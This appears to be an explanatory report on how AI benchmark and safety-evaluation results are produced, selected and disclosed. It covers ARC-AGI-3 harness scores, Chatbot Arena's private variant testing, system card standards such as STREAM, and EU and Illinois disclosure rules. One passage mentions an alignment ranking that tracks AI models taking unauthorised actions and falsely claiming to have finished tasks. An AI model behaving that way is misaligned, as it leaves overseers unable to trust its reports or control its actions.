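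OpenAI gains from the higher score, but its argument is reasonable. Unlike the hand-built harness that ARC Prize objected to, the two settings were not made for ARC-AGI-3, and any paying developer can switch them on. Using the same interface for every model can also disadvantage those that depend more on the features it removes. The 99.9% score is probably more useful to a business that wants to know what Astra can do in OpenAI's own products.

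A score from a developer's harness is useful for comparing models only if the other models get equivalent help. OpenAI's launch table put Astra's 99.9% next to 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5, both from the Standard harness. In a footnote, OpenAI disclosed that Astra had used the company's harness, but not how much difference this made. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, by the technology news site TNW, gives the like-for-like comparison with Sol as 62.7% against 7.8%, still an enormous improvement. TNW admits that its launch coverage had used 99.9% without the caveat. OpenAI's July test had already shown that Sol does much better with the same two settings, though on the public games, not the hidden ones.

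The launch table also gives the highest score at any level of effort. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, reports that the draft OpenAI sent to journalists had 98.6%. That is ARC Prize's result at maximum effort, while the published 99.9% is its result at high effort. ARC Prize uses a single run for each score, so the 1.3-point difference may be due to chance alone.

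### What counts as a verified score

ARC Prize has the most explicit rules. It verifies a score only through its official process on a hidden test set. Developers may publish their own scores on the public games, but ARC Prize asks them to state which data they used and that nobody has verified the result. Other submissions go on a separate Community Leaderboard after a light check. Only verified results may carry ARC Prize's badge, and each ARC-AGI-3 result must be labelled with the harness that produced it.

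ARC Prize calls its hidden set "Semi-Private" because it has to send the games to the developer's servers to test a commercial model. It requires the developer to agree not to keep the data, monitors the gap between public and hidden scores for signs of a leak, and replaces the benchmark about once a year.

ARC Prize takes donations from AI companies, as Epoch took money from OpenAI, but on different terms. Under its policy, donors get no privileged access to hidden games and can't edit or delay results. Staff with a personal interest in a company take no part in decisions about testing it. ARC Prize must publish a new model's results within 30 days of the model's release, so a developer can presumably still keep a bad result unpublished by never releasing the model.

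The policy also caps the cost of a run at $10,000. All 12 of Astra's runs exceeded the cap, and the policy makes no exception for such runs. At list prices, which may not be what ARC Prize paid, they cost about $358,500 in total, and the cheapest cost about $17,300. Publishing the costs lets readers see that the foundation broke its own limit, but a smaller developer could fairly ask whether it would get the same treatment.

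Epoch distinguishes its own runs from developers' mainly by describing how it tests. On the corrected FrontierMath, a model can use up to a million tokens (small pieces of text) per problem and can write and run Python code. Epoch publishes the prompt and the software, but it doesn't always use the same set-up. It tested GPT-5.2 Pro by hand on the ChatGPT website after technical trouble with its usual testing software, and labelled the score "manual run". Epoch's benchmark is also less well hidden from one developer than ARC Prize's is.

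Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, also runs its own tests, and its results were less favorable to Astra than most of OpenAI's launch table. According to TNW, Astra scored 61 on the company's Intelligence Index, the same as Sol and five points below Anthropic's Fable 5.1. The next day, Artificial Analysis released a new version of the index with harder tasks and more private test sets, to make it harder for developers to game. Scores from the two versions are not comparable, so anyone citing the index needs to give the version number.

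### A rival's score that changed

Developers also publish their competitors' scores, usually copied from public leaderboards. OpenAI's launch table listed Intelligence Index scores of 65.7 for Fable 5.1 and 61.2 for Astra, which OpenAI had nothing to gain from reporting. Both scores match Artificial Analysis's own results after rounding.

Fable 5.1's score on FrontierMath Tier 4 was less stable. Forlini compared archived copies of OpenAI's announcement and found 87.8% early in the afternoon of 3 September, 78% by 5.17 p.m. and 83% the next day. The page later went back to 87.8%. Out of 41 problems, these scores correspond to 36, 32, 34 and 36 correct answers. Astra stayed at 40 correct answers throughout, so its lead briefly grew from four problems to eight.

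OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations have noise "within a few percentage points". Epoch's two runs of GPT-5 Pro allow a rough check. The model solved six problems in each run, but only four were the same, so four others were solved in just one run. If chance decided each of those four, two runs would typically differ by about two correct answers, or 4.9 points on the corrected Tier 4. The change from 87.8% to 83% is about that size, so noise could explain it. The drop to 78% is twice the typical difference, which is unusual but not impossible. Astra's lead of four problems over Fable 5.1 is not conclusive either. The estimate is crude because it comes from an older model on the uncorrected problems, and the two runs used different harnesses.

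Some of OpenAI's revisions helped Anthropic. On HealthBench Professional, a medical benchmark, OpenAI raised Fable 5.1's score by 1.5 points and Opus 5's by 1.9. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Forlini that companies can quickly rerun tests under different conditions to get better numbers, which helps their marketing. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI, an AI company, was less suspicious because model versions, harnesses and grading are often still changing in the last days before a launch. He would like companies that revise a score to report what they changed about the test. In a footnote to its table, OpenAI says it tested the Claude models on HealthBench Professional itself, but the FrontierMath row has no footnote.

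## Chatbot Arena and Llama 4: choosing which results to submit

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard that runs its own tests, as Epoch and ARC Prize do. But a developer can enter several unreleased versions of a model, see their scores privately and then decide which version to release. A third party therefore produces the published score, but the developer selects it, as with the single pass reported from several tries in the earlier safety test example.

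Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started Chatbot Arena in 2023. It later became a company called LMArena, which is now called Arena. A visitor types in any question, gets answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better answer or declares a tie.

Simply counting wins would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method also common in sports rankings. Each model gets a rating R, and the chance that model A beats model B is

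P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

Two models with equal ratings each win half the time. A model with a 100-point lead wins 64% of votes, and one with a 400-point lead wins 91%. Software finds the ratings that best fit all the votes, so it can compare two models through shared opponents even if no visitor has compared them directly. The rating measures which answers visitors prefer, and visitors may prefer a friendly answer to a correct one.

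### Two versions of Maverick

In early April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone can download, and publicised its high rank on Chatbot Arena. According to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, Maverick rose to second place, but users were confused because they did not find it better than models ranked below it. Meta had entered a slightly different version, "optimized for conversationality". A Meta spokesperson told The Verge that this was a chat version the company had experimented with. When Arena added the released version a few days later, the press reported that it ranked 32nd.

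Willison (2025), a software developer with a widely read blog, quotes Arena's response. Arena released more than 2,000 battles (votes between two models) for public inspection and promised to update its policies. It said Meta's reading of the rules did not match what Arena expected from developers, and that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to please voters.

As with o3's 25% on FrontierMath, the score may have been accurate for a model the public could not use. But second place was very misleading as evidence about the downloadable Maverick.

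### The Leaderboard Illusion

Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that Arena's rules gave a few large companies several advantages. The researchers studied about 2 million battles and 243 public models from 42 providers. Arena removes private models from the data it releases, so they also collected 5,864 battles from the site between January and March 2025, in which they asked the anonymous models who had trained them.

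The researchers attributed 27 private models to Meta, ten to Google and seven to Amazon. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that interpret images. A model's answer about who made it is not proof, and two of Meta's 27 gave an identifying answer only once. But Meta's total would still look unusual unless the researchers were wrong about most of the 27.

Eight of the paper's 13 authors worked at Cohere, which competes with these companies and enters its own models on Arena. They disclose this, and say the study began when Arena seemed to be showing a Cohere model to visitors less often than rival models.

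The companies also received very different amounts of data. A company that runs its model on its own servers sees every question Arena's visitors ask the model, while a company whose model runs elsewhere may have to request a 20% sample. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%. The 83 models with downloadable weights but restrictive licences together received 29.7%, and the 41 fully open-source models received 8.9%.

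Part of the gap comes from how often Arena shows each model. On their busiest days, individual models from OpenAI and Google appeared in about 34% of the battles the researchers collected, compared with 3.3% for a model from the start-up Reka. These are the highest daily figures from samples of 100 to 200 battles, so a company with many models had more chances to record a high one, which is a mild version of the flaw the researchers criticise.

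Arena had also almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, though it officially listed only 47 as retired. In a simulation with four models, removing one halfway through while the mix of questions was changing altered the ranking of the other three.

To estimate how much private testing and access to data can raise a score, the researchers ran three experiments:

- **Simulated private testing.** With 20 variants of differing quality, the best score was about 50 points higher than with a single variant.
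- **Real private testing.** They entered two identical copies of a small Cohere model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.
- **Training on Arena data.** They trained three copies of a model on mixtures with no Arena data, 30% and 70%. The copies won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of comparisons with a Meta model on ArenaHard, a set of 500 questions taken from the site. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, the copies with Arena data did slightly worse than the one without.

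The last result suggests that a developer can learn to please Arena's voters without making its model more capable in general.

### Arena's reply

Arena published a detailed reply, which accepted some recommendations and rejected most of the main claims.

| Claim in the paper | Arena's reply | Still disputed? |
|---|---|---|
| Private testing can raise a score substantially | About 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero with new votes | Yes |
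| Identical models can get different scores | The margins of error overlap | No, but choosing the higher score still exploits the error |
| A few companies get preferential access to private testing | Any provider may test as many variants as capacity allows | Yes |
| The policy was unstated | It had been public since March 2024 | Partly |
| Arena data can improve performance by 112% | The test used ArenaHard and an AI judge, with no human votes | The size of any gain on the live site is unknown |
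| Open-source models get 8.9% of the data | Open models account for 40.9% | Hardly, since the paper's two open categories add up to 38.6% |

On the first claim, Arena objected to the figure of a "100+" point gain. One summary in the paper gives a gain of about 100 points for ten variants, but the main text and appendix give about 50 points for 20. Arena also pointed out that the researchers had chosen how much the simulated variants differed, and that this choice determines the size of the simulated gain.

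Arena defended its fairness by saying it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. But Singh and colleagues say that Cohere had never tested privately before this research, so the figure does not show that Cohere knew about the option earlier. They also found no private models from academic laboratories.

The policy was less secret than the paper suggests. A year earlier, Willison (2024) had quoted a passage from it that allowed developers to test unreleased models anonymously. But Arena promised in its reply that a future version would "explicitly state" that developers may test several variants, which suggests the old text had not made this clear.

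Arena also defended the practice itself, saying that helping models suit millions of people's preferences is "a positive thing", according to The Decoder. A higher score can reflect a better model or chance, depending on how the variants differ.

The paper later appeared at NeurIPS, a leading peer-reviewed AI conference. Its acceptance there could not show how much Meta had gained, because the scores of Meta's private variants remained unpublished.

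### What the best of 27 is worth

Suppose a company tests 27 equally good variants and the errors in their ratings follow a normal distribution. On average, the highest of the 27 errors is 2.0 standard deviations above zero. Singh and colleagues calculate that the standard deviation is about 347/√n rating points after n votes against opponents of similar strength.

With 3,000 votes, the standard deviation is 6.3 points, so the best variant scores about 13 points too high on average. With 1,000 votes, the standard deviation is 11 points and the best variant scores about 22 points too high. The 11-point figure is realistic, because the margins of error that Arena reported for the two identical Cohere models imply about the same standard deviation.

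For 50 identical variants and 3,000 votes, the paper gives an excess of 17.7 points, compared with Arena's 11. The paper's approximation is too high for small numbers of variants. The exact average is about 14, so the two sides' figures are fairly close in this case.

A 13-point advantage raises a model's chance of winning a vote against an equal opponent from 50% to only 52%, but it can still move the model several places up the leaderboard where many models have similar ratings.

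Real variants also differ in quality, so the one with the highest score is probably better than average as well as luckier. If the variants' true ratings are normally distributed too, the combined standard deviation is √(σ_true² + σ_error²). The real share of the winner's advantage is σ_true² / (σ_true² + σ_error²). For 27 variants with 3,000 votes each, this gives:

| Standard deviation of true ratings | Winner's average lead over a typical variant | Real difference | Luck |
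|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 13 points | 0 | 13 |
| 10 points | 24 points | 17 | 7 |
| 20 points | 42 points | 38 | 4 |

When the variants differ more, a company gains more from testing them, but a smaller share of that gain is error. Much of the dispute is about the part that isn't error. Singh and colleagues count the whole lead as bias, while Arena counts the real part as a benefit of finding a better model. Both are reasonable answers to different questions. The 38 points are real in the sense that visitors would go on preferring that variant. But the variant may be no better at tasks that visitors seldom try, and users don't benefit if the company releases another version, as Meta did. A company that tests only one variant also loses the chance to pick the best of several, even if its models are equally good on average.

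Arena can remove the part of the score that is due to luck by testing the chosen variant again and using only votes cast after the choice, because the new score is as likely to be too low as too high. In the first row of the table, the 13 points would disappear on average, while in the third row the score would fall by only four. If Arena instead added 2,000 new votes to the old 3,000, the excess in the first row would fall from 13 points to about eight. Pooling the votes reduces the error, but the error becomes negligible only when the new votes greatly outnumber the old.

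### The rules in 2026

Arena's policy of 30 April 2026 openly allows every developer to test several variants of an unreleased model, within the site's capacity. Each variant gets an anonymous label and stays on the site until it has at least 1,000 votes and a stable rating, unless the developer withdraws it first. Arena then gives the developer the results privately and shares conversation data to help improve the model.

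When a model that Arena has tested anonymously is released, its score is "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive. In the 2025 reply, Arena promised a threshold of 2,000 new votes, but only for companies that had tested more than ten models in parallel. The current rule applies to every anonymously tested model, but it does not specify how many new votes are needed or whether the old votes still count towards the final score.

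The policy is stricter about the Maverick problem. The leaderboard includes only publicly available models and some that a developer has promised to release within two weeks. For the unreleased models, the developer must confirm in writing that the public will get the same model, and Arena removes the model if the two versions differ. Arena does not stop testing a public model at the developer's request, and it publishes the score.

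Arena now keeps a public list of retired models, as Singh and colleagues had recommended. But its policy leaves out their two main proposals, which were to publish the score of every private variant and to set a fixed limit on how many a company can test at once, for example three. Readers still cannot see how many variants a company tried, just as readers of medical journals could not see how many antidepressant trials were missing.

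### Arena's money and customers

The companies on the leaderboard are also LMArena's customers. LMArena (2026) announced in January that it had raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion. It named OpenAI, Google and xAI among the organisations it works with, and said it earns money by selling evaluations to AI laboratories and other businesses.

By October, Arena had raised another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, and its annualised revenue had passed $100 million, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). UA.News' *Arena raises $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation* describes the paid service as detailed analysis of a model's performance, based on community feedback.

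None of this shows that paying customers get better ranks. Visitors vote without knowing which model wrote which answer, and Arena has published the software that calculates the ratings. But the company decides how often to show each model, when to retire it and how much private testing to allow, and these decisions affect the companies that pay it. This conflict of interest may matter more for safety assessments in future, since UA.News reports that Arena has added an alignment ranking covering behaviour such as taking unauthorised actions and falsely claiming to have finished a task.

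### Before citing a rank

An assessment report that wants to use an Arena rank should first ask:

- Is the ranked version the one that people can use, with the same settings?
- How many variants did the developer test, and did it choose this one because of its Arena score?
- Does the score rest on votes cast after that choice, or is it still preliminary?
- How many votes are there, and does the margin of error overlap with those of the models just above and below?
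- Did the developer train on Arena data, and does the model also do well on tests where such training would not help?
- Does the developer pay Arena for evaluations?

Only the developer or Arena can answer some of these questions. If neither does, the report can still cite the score, with its date and margin of error, as evidence of what visitors preferred, but it should not treat a lead of a few points as a difference in ability. In April 2025, a report could accurately have said that an experimental version of Maverick, which Meta had tuned for conversation and not released, ranked second in visitors' votes.

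## Developers' safety reports: what they must disclose and what they leave out

Most public evidence on dangerous abilities, such as whether a model would help someone grow a dangerous virus, comes from the system cards that developers publish with their models. Chatbot Arena can't provide this evidence because its visitors can tell which of two answers they prefer, but not whether an answer would help someone grow a virus. Few people would want a public website for such tests either.

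Developers can run tests that outsiders usually cannot, because they have the model before its release, can switch off its safeguards and often own private sets of questions. They also decide what to publish. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, found little consistency between model cards, many of which lacked basic information about how the developer had run its tests.

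Researchers proposed model cards in 2019. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) points out that the original template has no dedicated place for safety tests. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) compared ten cards with published guidelines on AI ethics and found that developers wrote mostly about capability and reliability, and neglected subjects such as fairness and users' autonomy.

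### What a reader needs to judge a score

In April 2025 OpenAI reported that o3 had scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, in which models troubleshoot laboratory procedures. The earlier o1 had also scored 59%, so o3 seemed no better at this potentially dangerous skill. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, explain that this was misleading because OpenAI had used a version of the test in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, which created the test, later gave both models its recommended version, in which they have to find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. The easier version may have been unable to show this difference.

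OpenAI did state which version it had used, and SecureBio published its recommendation only after the card appeared, so there is no sign that OpenAI was hiding anything. But a reader would have had to know the test well to see the problem. To judge a score like this one, readers need at least:

- The model version, and whether its safeguards were on. A model that refuses to answer gets a low score, which reveals little about what it could do if someone got past the safeguards.
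- The task set, including the number of questions, an example and any changes the developer made. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 gives results on 33 private questions about biological weapons but no sample question, so readers can't tell whether the model had to recall facts or make plans.
- The effort to draw out the model's full ability, which researchers call elicitation. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that testers may allow less computing time, fewer attempts or weaker tools than later users will have.
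- A human baseline. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with other Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts, the model was ahead on three of six tests and roughly level on the other three. (On the virology test the experts had answered the harder version, so that comparison flatters the model.)
- The number of runs and the uncertainty of the score.
- The result that would have changed the developer's conclusion. Without it, a company can look at almost any score and then call it reassuring.

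A score from a short test can be too uncertain to show whether a model is below a safety threshold. Suppose a model answers 24 of 33 questions correctly, or 73%. The standard error is √(0.73 × 0.27 / 33), or about 8 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 58% to 88%. If the developer had decided to add safeguards at 80%, the model's true accuracy could be on either side of that threshold. A card that gave only "73%, below our threshold" would be accurate, but readers could not tell from it how uncertain the result was.

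Even a complete card can leave open whether a model has a harmful ability. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), current tests generally cannot rule one out. A high score shows that the model can do the task in the test, but a low score may mean only that the testers did not try hard enough to elicit the ability. Missing details about elicitation therefore matter most when a developer reports that its model is safe.

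### The STREAM standard

In August 2025 McCaslin and colleagues published a much longer list, a reporting standard called STREAM, after consulting 23 experts from governments, civil society, universities and AI companies. The first version covers benchmark tests of chemical and biological abilities and has 28 criteria in six groups.

| Group | Criteria | What a developer should report, for example |
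|---|---|---|
| Relevance to the threat | 3 | A sample question and answer |
| Test design and grading | 9 | The number of questions, and how well graders agreed |
| Elicitation | 3 | The exact model version and the active safeguards |
| The model's results | 3 | The uncertainty and the number of runs |
| Comparison with people or another baseline | 5 | Who the human experts were and how they took the test |
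| Interpretation | 5 | What evidence would have overturned the conclusion, and how long staff had to study the results before release |

Each criterion has a minimum that earns partial credit and a longer list of details that earns full credit. Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automatic grading, so no single test requires all 28.

When a detail is too sensitive to publish, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the developer share it with an independent third party, such as a government's AI security institute, and include that party's statement in the card. The developer can then earn credit without publishing the detail.

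STREAM grades how well a test is reported rather than how good the test is. A developer could score very well with an easy, badly designed test by describing it fully, although expert readers could then see how bad it was. The criteria also do not cover uplift studies, so a STREAM score would not help anyone judge the Anthropic study that Bengio and colleagues cited for the largest uplift effect.

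### Three real cards

Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to three developers' documents from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They scored each chemical or biological test separately and counted a criterion if the developer had met it at least partially.

| Developer's card | Criteria met at least partially |
|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 11 of 20 on a test of laboratory protocols, 8 of 22 on long-form questions about biological risk |
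| Anthropic Claude Opus 4 | At most 11 of 23 on any test |
| Google DeepMind Gemini 2.5 Pro | At most 5 of 19 on any test |

The developers left out different information. Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals for the virology test but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no confidence intervals. Reed and colleagues found that a hypothetical report combining the three developers' best treatment of each criterion would meet 16 of 23 criteria at least partially, and eight of them fully. Much of the improvement would take little work, since a developer could copy the number of questions or the experts' scores from the paper that introduced the test.

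None of the three companies met the other seven criteria, which included giving a sample question, fully describing the elicitation, and stating what evidence would have led to a different conclusion. Anthropic published a threshold for individual tests but did not state what combination of results would have led it to rate the risk higher or lower.

These scores have several limitations. All three researchers had helped write STREAM, so they were grading the companies against their own standard, which did not exist when the companies wrote the cards. To reduce the risk of bias, they had two people assess most of the tests separately and sent the judgements to the companies for comment, but only one person made the first assessment of the Gemini card. The sample also comes from companies that were already among the most open, and other developers published too little to score. Reed and colleagues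 have the impression that cards have become more detailed over time, so the scores may not apply to the cards of 2026.

### Evaluation Cards: a count across thousands of models

Applying STREAM takes experts many hours per card. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, automated a simpler check and ran it on public results for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. They collected 101,843 results according to the paper's summary, or 101,955 according to its main text. The results, which include developers' own scores, come from leaderboards, testing software and direct contributions. Software matches different names for the same model or test, then computes four signals.

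| Signal | How the software computes it | What Reuel and colleagues found |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | It flags a result if the settings needed for a rerun are missing | 96.5% of 50,461 results lack at least one setting |
| Completeness | It calculates what share of 28 fields somebody has filled in for each benchmark | The median benchmark has 10.7% |
| Provenance | It records whether the developer, a third party or both together reported the result, and adds known risks of the benchmark | Only one party has reported 98.2% of 49,865 pairs of model and benchmark |
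| Comparability | It flags differences of more than 5% between set-ups or reporters, and lists the settings that differ | In 94 of 181 groups with results from several organisations, scores differ by more than 5% |

For an ordinary test, the reproducibility check requires only two settings: the maximum answer length and the temperature, which controls how much the model varies its answers. The maximum length is missing for 95.6% of results and the temperature for 93.9%. For agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, the software also checks for the harness, the test plan and limits such as time or cost. Nobody had recorded the plan or the limits for any agent result.

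Developers disclosed less of the information needed to reproduce their scores than third parties did. For the 180 pairs of model and benchmark where both had published a score, third parties had filled in 16.6% of the reproducibility fields on average and developers 0.0%. The comparison is like for like, but 180 pairs is a tiny part of the collection.

The completeness figure is harder to interpret. A score of 10.7% equals three fields out of 28. Many of the fields come from a separate set of automatically written benchmark descriptions, and the software found matching descriptions for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks. For the other 424, those fields were probably empty even if the original paper contained the information. Reuel and colleagues describe the gaps as information missing from the public record, but some of it is more likely missing only from the database.

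The 5% threshold for disagreement also does not account for chance. On a 40-question test, a difference of two answers reaches it. The threshold is useful for finding scores that need an explanation, but reaching it does not show that anyone made a mistake.

A smaller share of results came only from developers on safety benchmarks than on other benchmarks. The share was 0.8% for safety, compared with 15.1% for agents. These figures count only scores published in a usable form, so they do not mean that outsiders have repeated the private biological tests in system cards.

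Reuel and colleagues give no grades and let readers choose between a technical view and a plain summary. If a prompt is missing, the summary includes a sentence saying that nobody has documented how the testers prompted the model. That sentence would be easy to copy into an assessment report.

Dhar and colleagues propose a shorter summary with a confusingly similar name, EvalCards. When they filled one in for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, they could not identify the scoring rule for six of 11 capability tests and found no safety tests or outside risk assessments. The model is an unfinished base version for other developers to build on, which may partly explain the missing safety tests but not the missing scoring rules.

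### The Transparency Index

Researchers at Stanford and other universities compile the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies on 100 disclosure items. These extend far beyond testing and include training data, water use and whistleblower protection. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), published in December 2025, reports an average score of 40.69 out of 100 for 13 companies. IBM scored 95, and xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle.

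Most of the 13 companies reported some tests of abilities and risks, but few gave enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used, so readers can't rule out that a model had already seen some of the questions.

AI developers supply much of the information that researchers use to score their transparency. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists seven companies that submitted their own reports: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI and Writer. The researchers compiled the reports for the other six from public sources. Companies that wrote their own reports, and spent more time discussing them with the researchers, scored considerably higher, so the scores partly reflect how much effort a company put into the assessment.

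The effort a company puts into reporting does not fully explain how much it discloses. OpenAI submitted a report and Anthropic did not, yet Anthropic disclosed enough to satisfy almost every item that OpenAI satisfied, plus several more. Wan and colleagues name only two items on which OpenAI did better: its rewards for people who report flaws and its policy on deleting data.

The average was 58 in 2024, and part of the fall since then comes from changes to the Index. The team rewrote many of the items, added companies such as xAI and Alibaba, and no longer had a report from every company. In 2024 all 14 companies had written one, and these reports contained new information on 16.6 items on average. Some of the decline also reflects less disclosure. AI21 Labs, for example, published its computing and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

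The Index scores companies on disclosure, so a company can get a high score for openly describing a dangerous model. Kevin Klyman, one of the lead authors, took a job at Google in October 2025. Wan and colleagues disclose this and report that the team had finalized all the scores before he left and that a colleague reviewed his work.

### What the EU's AI Office receives

A gap in a public card is less serious if a regulator can see what is missing. The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, who can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 or by other means. In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the Code's drafting said they assumed its safety and security chapter would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

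A company that signs this chapter must send a Model Report to the AI Office, a part of the European Commission, before it puts the model on the EU market. Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the report includes:

- a description of the model, its versions, its expected uses and the instructions that govern its behaviour;
- a detailed argument that the risks are acceptable, with the safety margin and the foreseeable conditions under which the argument would fail;
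- all test results relevant to the most serious risks, with the method, scoring and elicitation, and a comparison with people where one applies;
- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and more if the AI Office asks;
- the access and resources that internal and outside testers had;
- any available reports by outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows;
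- the safeguards and their limits, and the company's plans for the model over the next six months.

The random samples, the elicitation and the conditions under which the argument would fail closely match the three items that Reed and colleagues could not find in any public card. Random selection is particularly useful because it stops a company from sending five flattering examples. The phrase "all results" also directly addresses selective reporting, but the AI Office would need another source, such as an employee or an outside tester, to learn of a result that a company had left out.

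Most of what developers report to the AI Office stays out of public view. Signatories publish a summary where it is needed to assess or reduce the risks, and they may remove trade secrets and anything that would weaken their safeguards. The AI Office must handle what it receives under the Act's confidentiality rules. An outside evaluator controls the publication of its own findings, so some of the evidence may reach the public through the evaluator.

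### When outsiders must test the model

The Code also requires signatories to have independent external evaluators test the model. According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki, a developer is exempt only if it can show that the model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies with the Code, or if it cannot appoint a qualified evaluator.

Both exceptions could considerably weaken the rule. The case that a model is "similarly safe" depends partly on benchmark scores, which will often come from the developer. Few organisations have the skills and security to test models for biological weapons risks, so a company could honestly fail to find a qualified tester. The AI Office then has to judge how seriously the company looked.

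After release, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards, again unless the model counts as similarly safe. The company must not train its models on the evaluators' tests without permission, or retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules. It can delay publication of their findings by at most 30 business days, except in rare cases where publishing would add to the danger. These terms are much better than those Epoch AI first accepted for FrontierMath, when it needed OpenAI's permission even to name its funder.

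The Code is less definite about how much access an evaluator should get. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, object that it calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what this means. They report that outside evaluators often get limited access, little information and not much time. They propose three levels of access, ranging from only sending inputs and reading outputs to examining the model's inner workings with comprehensive information about the model. If a card stated the level, readers could at least tell whether the evaluator could only query the model or could also inspect it thoroughly.

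### The Commission's powers

The duties applied to new models from 2 August 2025, but the Commission had no power to enforce them for a year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to request information, demand access to a model or order a recall, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). A request for information is probably the most useful of the three for checking a safety claim, because officials can ask how many times a developer ran a test, which no reader of a system card can do.

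The AI Act also requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. In March 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz reported in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* that they could find no summary from OpenAI, Google or xAI. They found five from other developers, of which four passed their assessment and one, Microsoft's summary for its Phi model, failed. These findings are some evidence of how developers treat a duty that nobody enforces. They show little about how the same companies behave now, because the Commission could not act until five months later.

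The AI Office will also need staff to read the reports it receives. The experts who drafted the safety chapter wanted the office's safety unit to grow to 100 people and called for much higher pay to attract specialists. Pesticide regulators also need staff to read thousand-page study reports, but they have more time to do it.

### Illinois: an audit every year

Illinois requires large AI developers to undergo independent audits as well as make safety disclosures. Its legislature passed Senate Bill 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in May 2026, and the bill has since become law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) compares it with the laws of California and New York, which require safety disclosures from large developers but not independent audits.

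Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) explains that the strictest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million whose models took more than 10^26 operations to train. Before releasing a new model, these developers must publish a transparency report that summarises their catastrophic risk assessments and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. They can redact some information, but according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, they must keep the unredacted version for five years.

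The audits begin on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies if that is later. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says that an independent auditor checks each year whether the developer has complied with the Act and assesses its internal controls. Law firms differ on when the rest of the Act starts. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026), written before the governor signed the bill, gives January 2027 for the Act and January 2028 for the reports and audits, while Cooley gives January 2028 for everything.

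| | EU Code of Practice | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary way to meet binding duties | Binding |
| What the outsider examines | The model | The company's compliance and internal controls |
| Timing | Around each release, with access afterwards | Every year from 2028 |
| Main exceptions | Similarly safe model, or no qualified evaluator | Smaller developers |
| What the public sees | At most a summary of the Model Report | A transparency report, and audit results under the Act's publication rules |

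An Illinois auditor does not have to test whether a model can help someone make a weapon. If a company promises only a weak test and runs it properly, the auditor may find nothing wrong. Inspections of the laboratories that conduct pesticide studies have the same limit. But an auditor who can compare the published report with the company's records could discover an omitted result that an outside evaluator with access only to the model would not.

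The developer hires the auditor, as in financial auditing, so an auditor who wants the job again next year has a reason to be lenient. The Act therefore has rules on auditors' competence and conflicts of interest. The EU and Illinois checks would work best together, and some developers will probably face both, since the largest ones sell in Europe and Illinois.

### The case for withholding detail

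Reed and colleagues suggest that developers leave out details for three reasons. A test question or a successful prompt could help an attacker. Elicitation methods may be commercially valuable. Published test questions may end up in training data and contaminate the test.

Security is the strongest of the three arguments for withholding material from biological and chemical tests, because even a list of a model's errors might show an attacker which steps to research elsewhere. The contamination argument is strong against publishing a whole test but weak against publishing one question. OpenAI set a precedent in 2024 by releasing sample questions from a study of biological threats with the dangerous parts blacked out.

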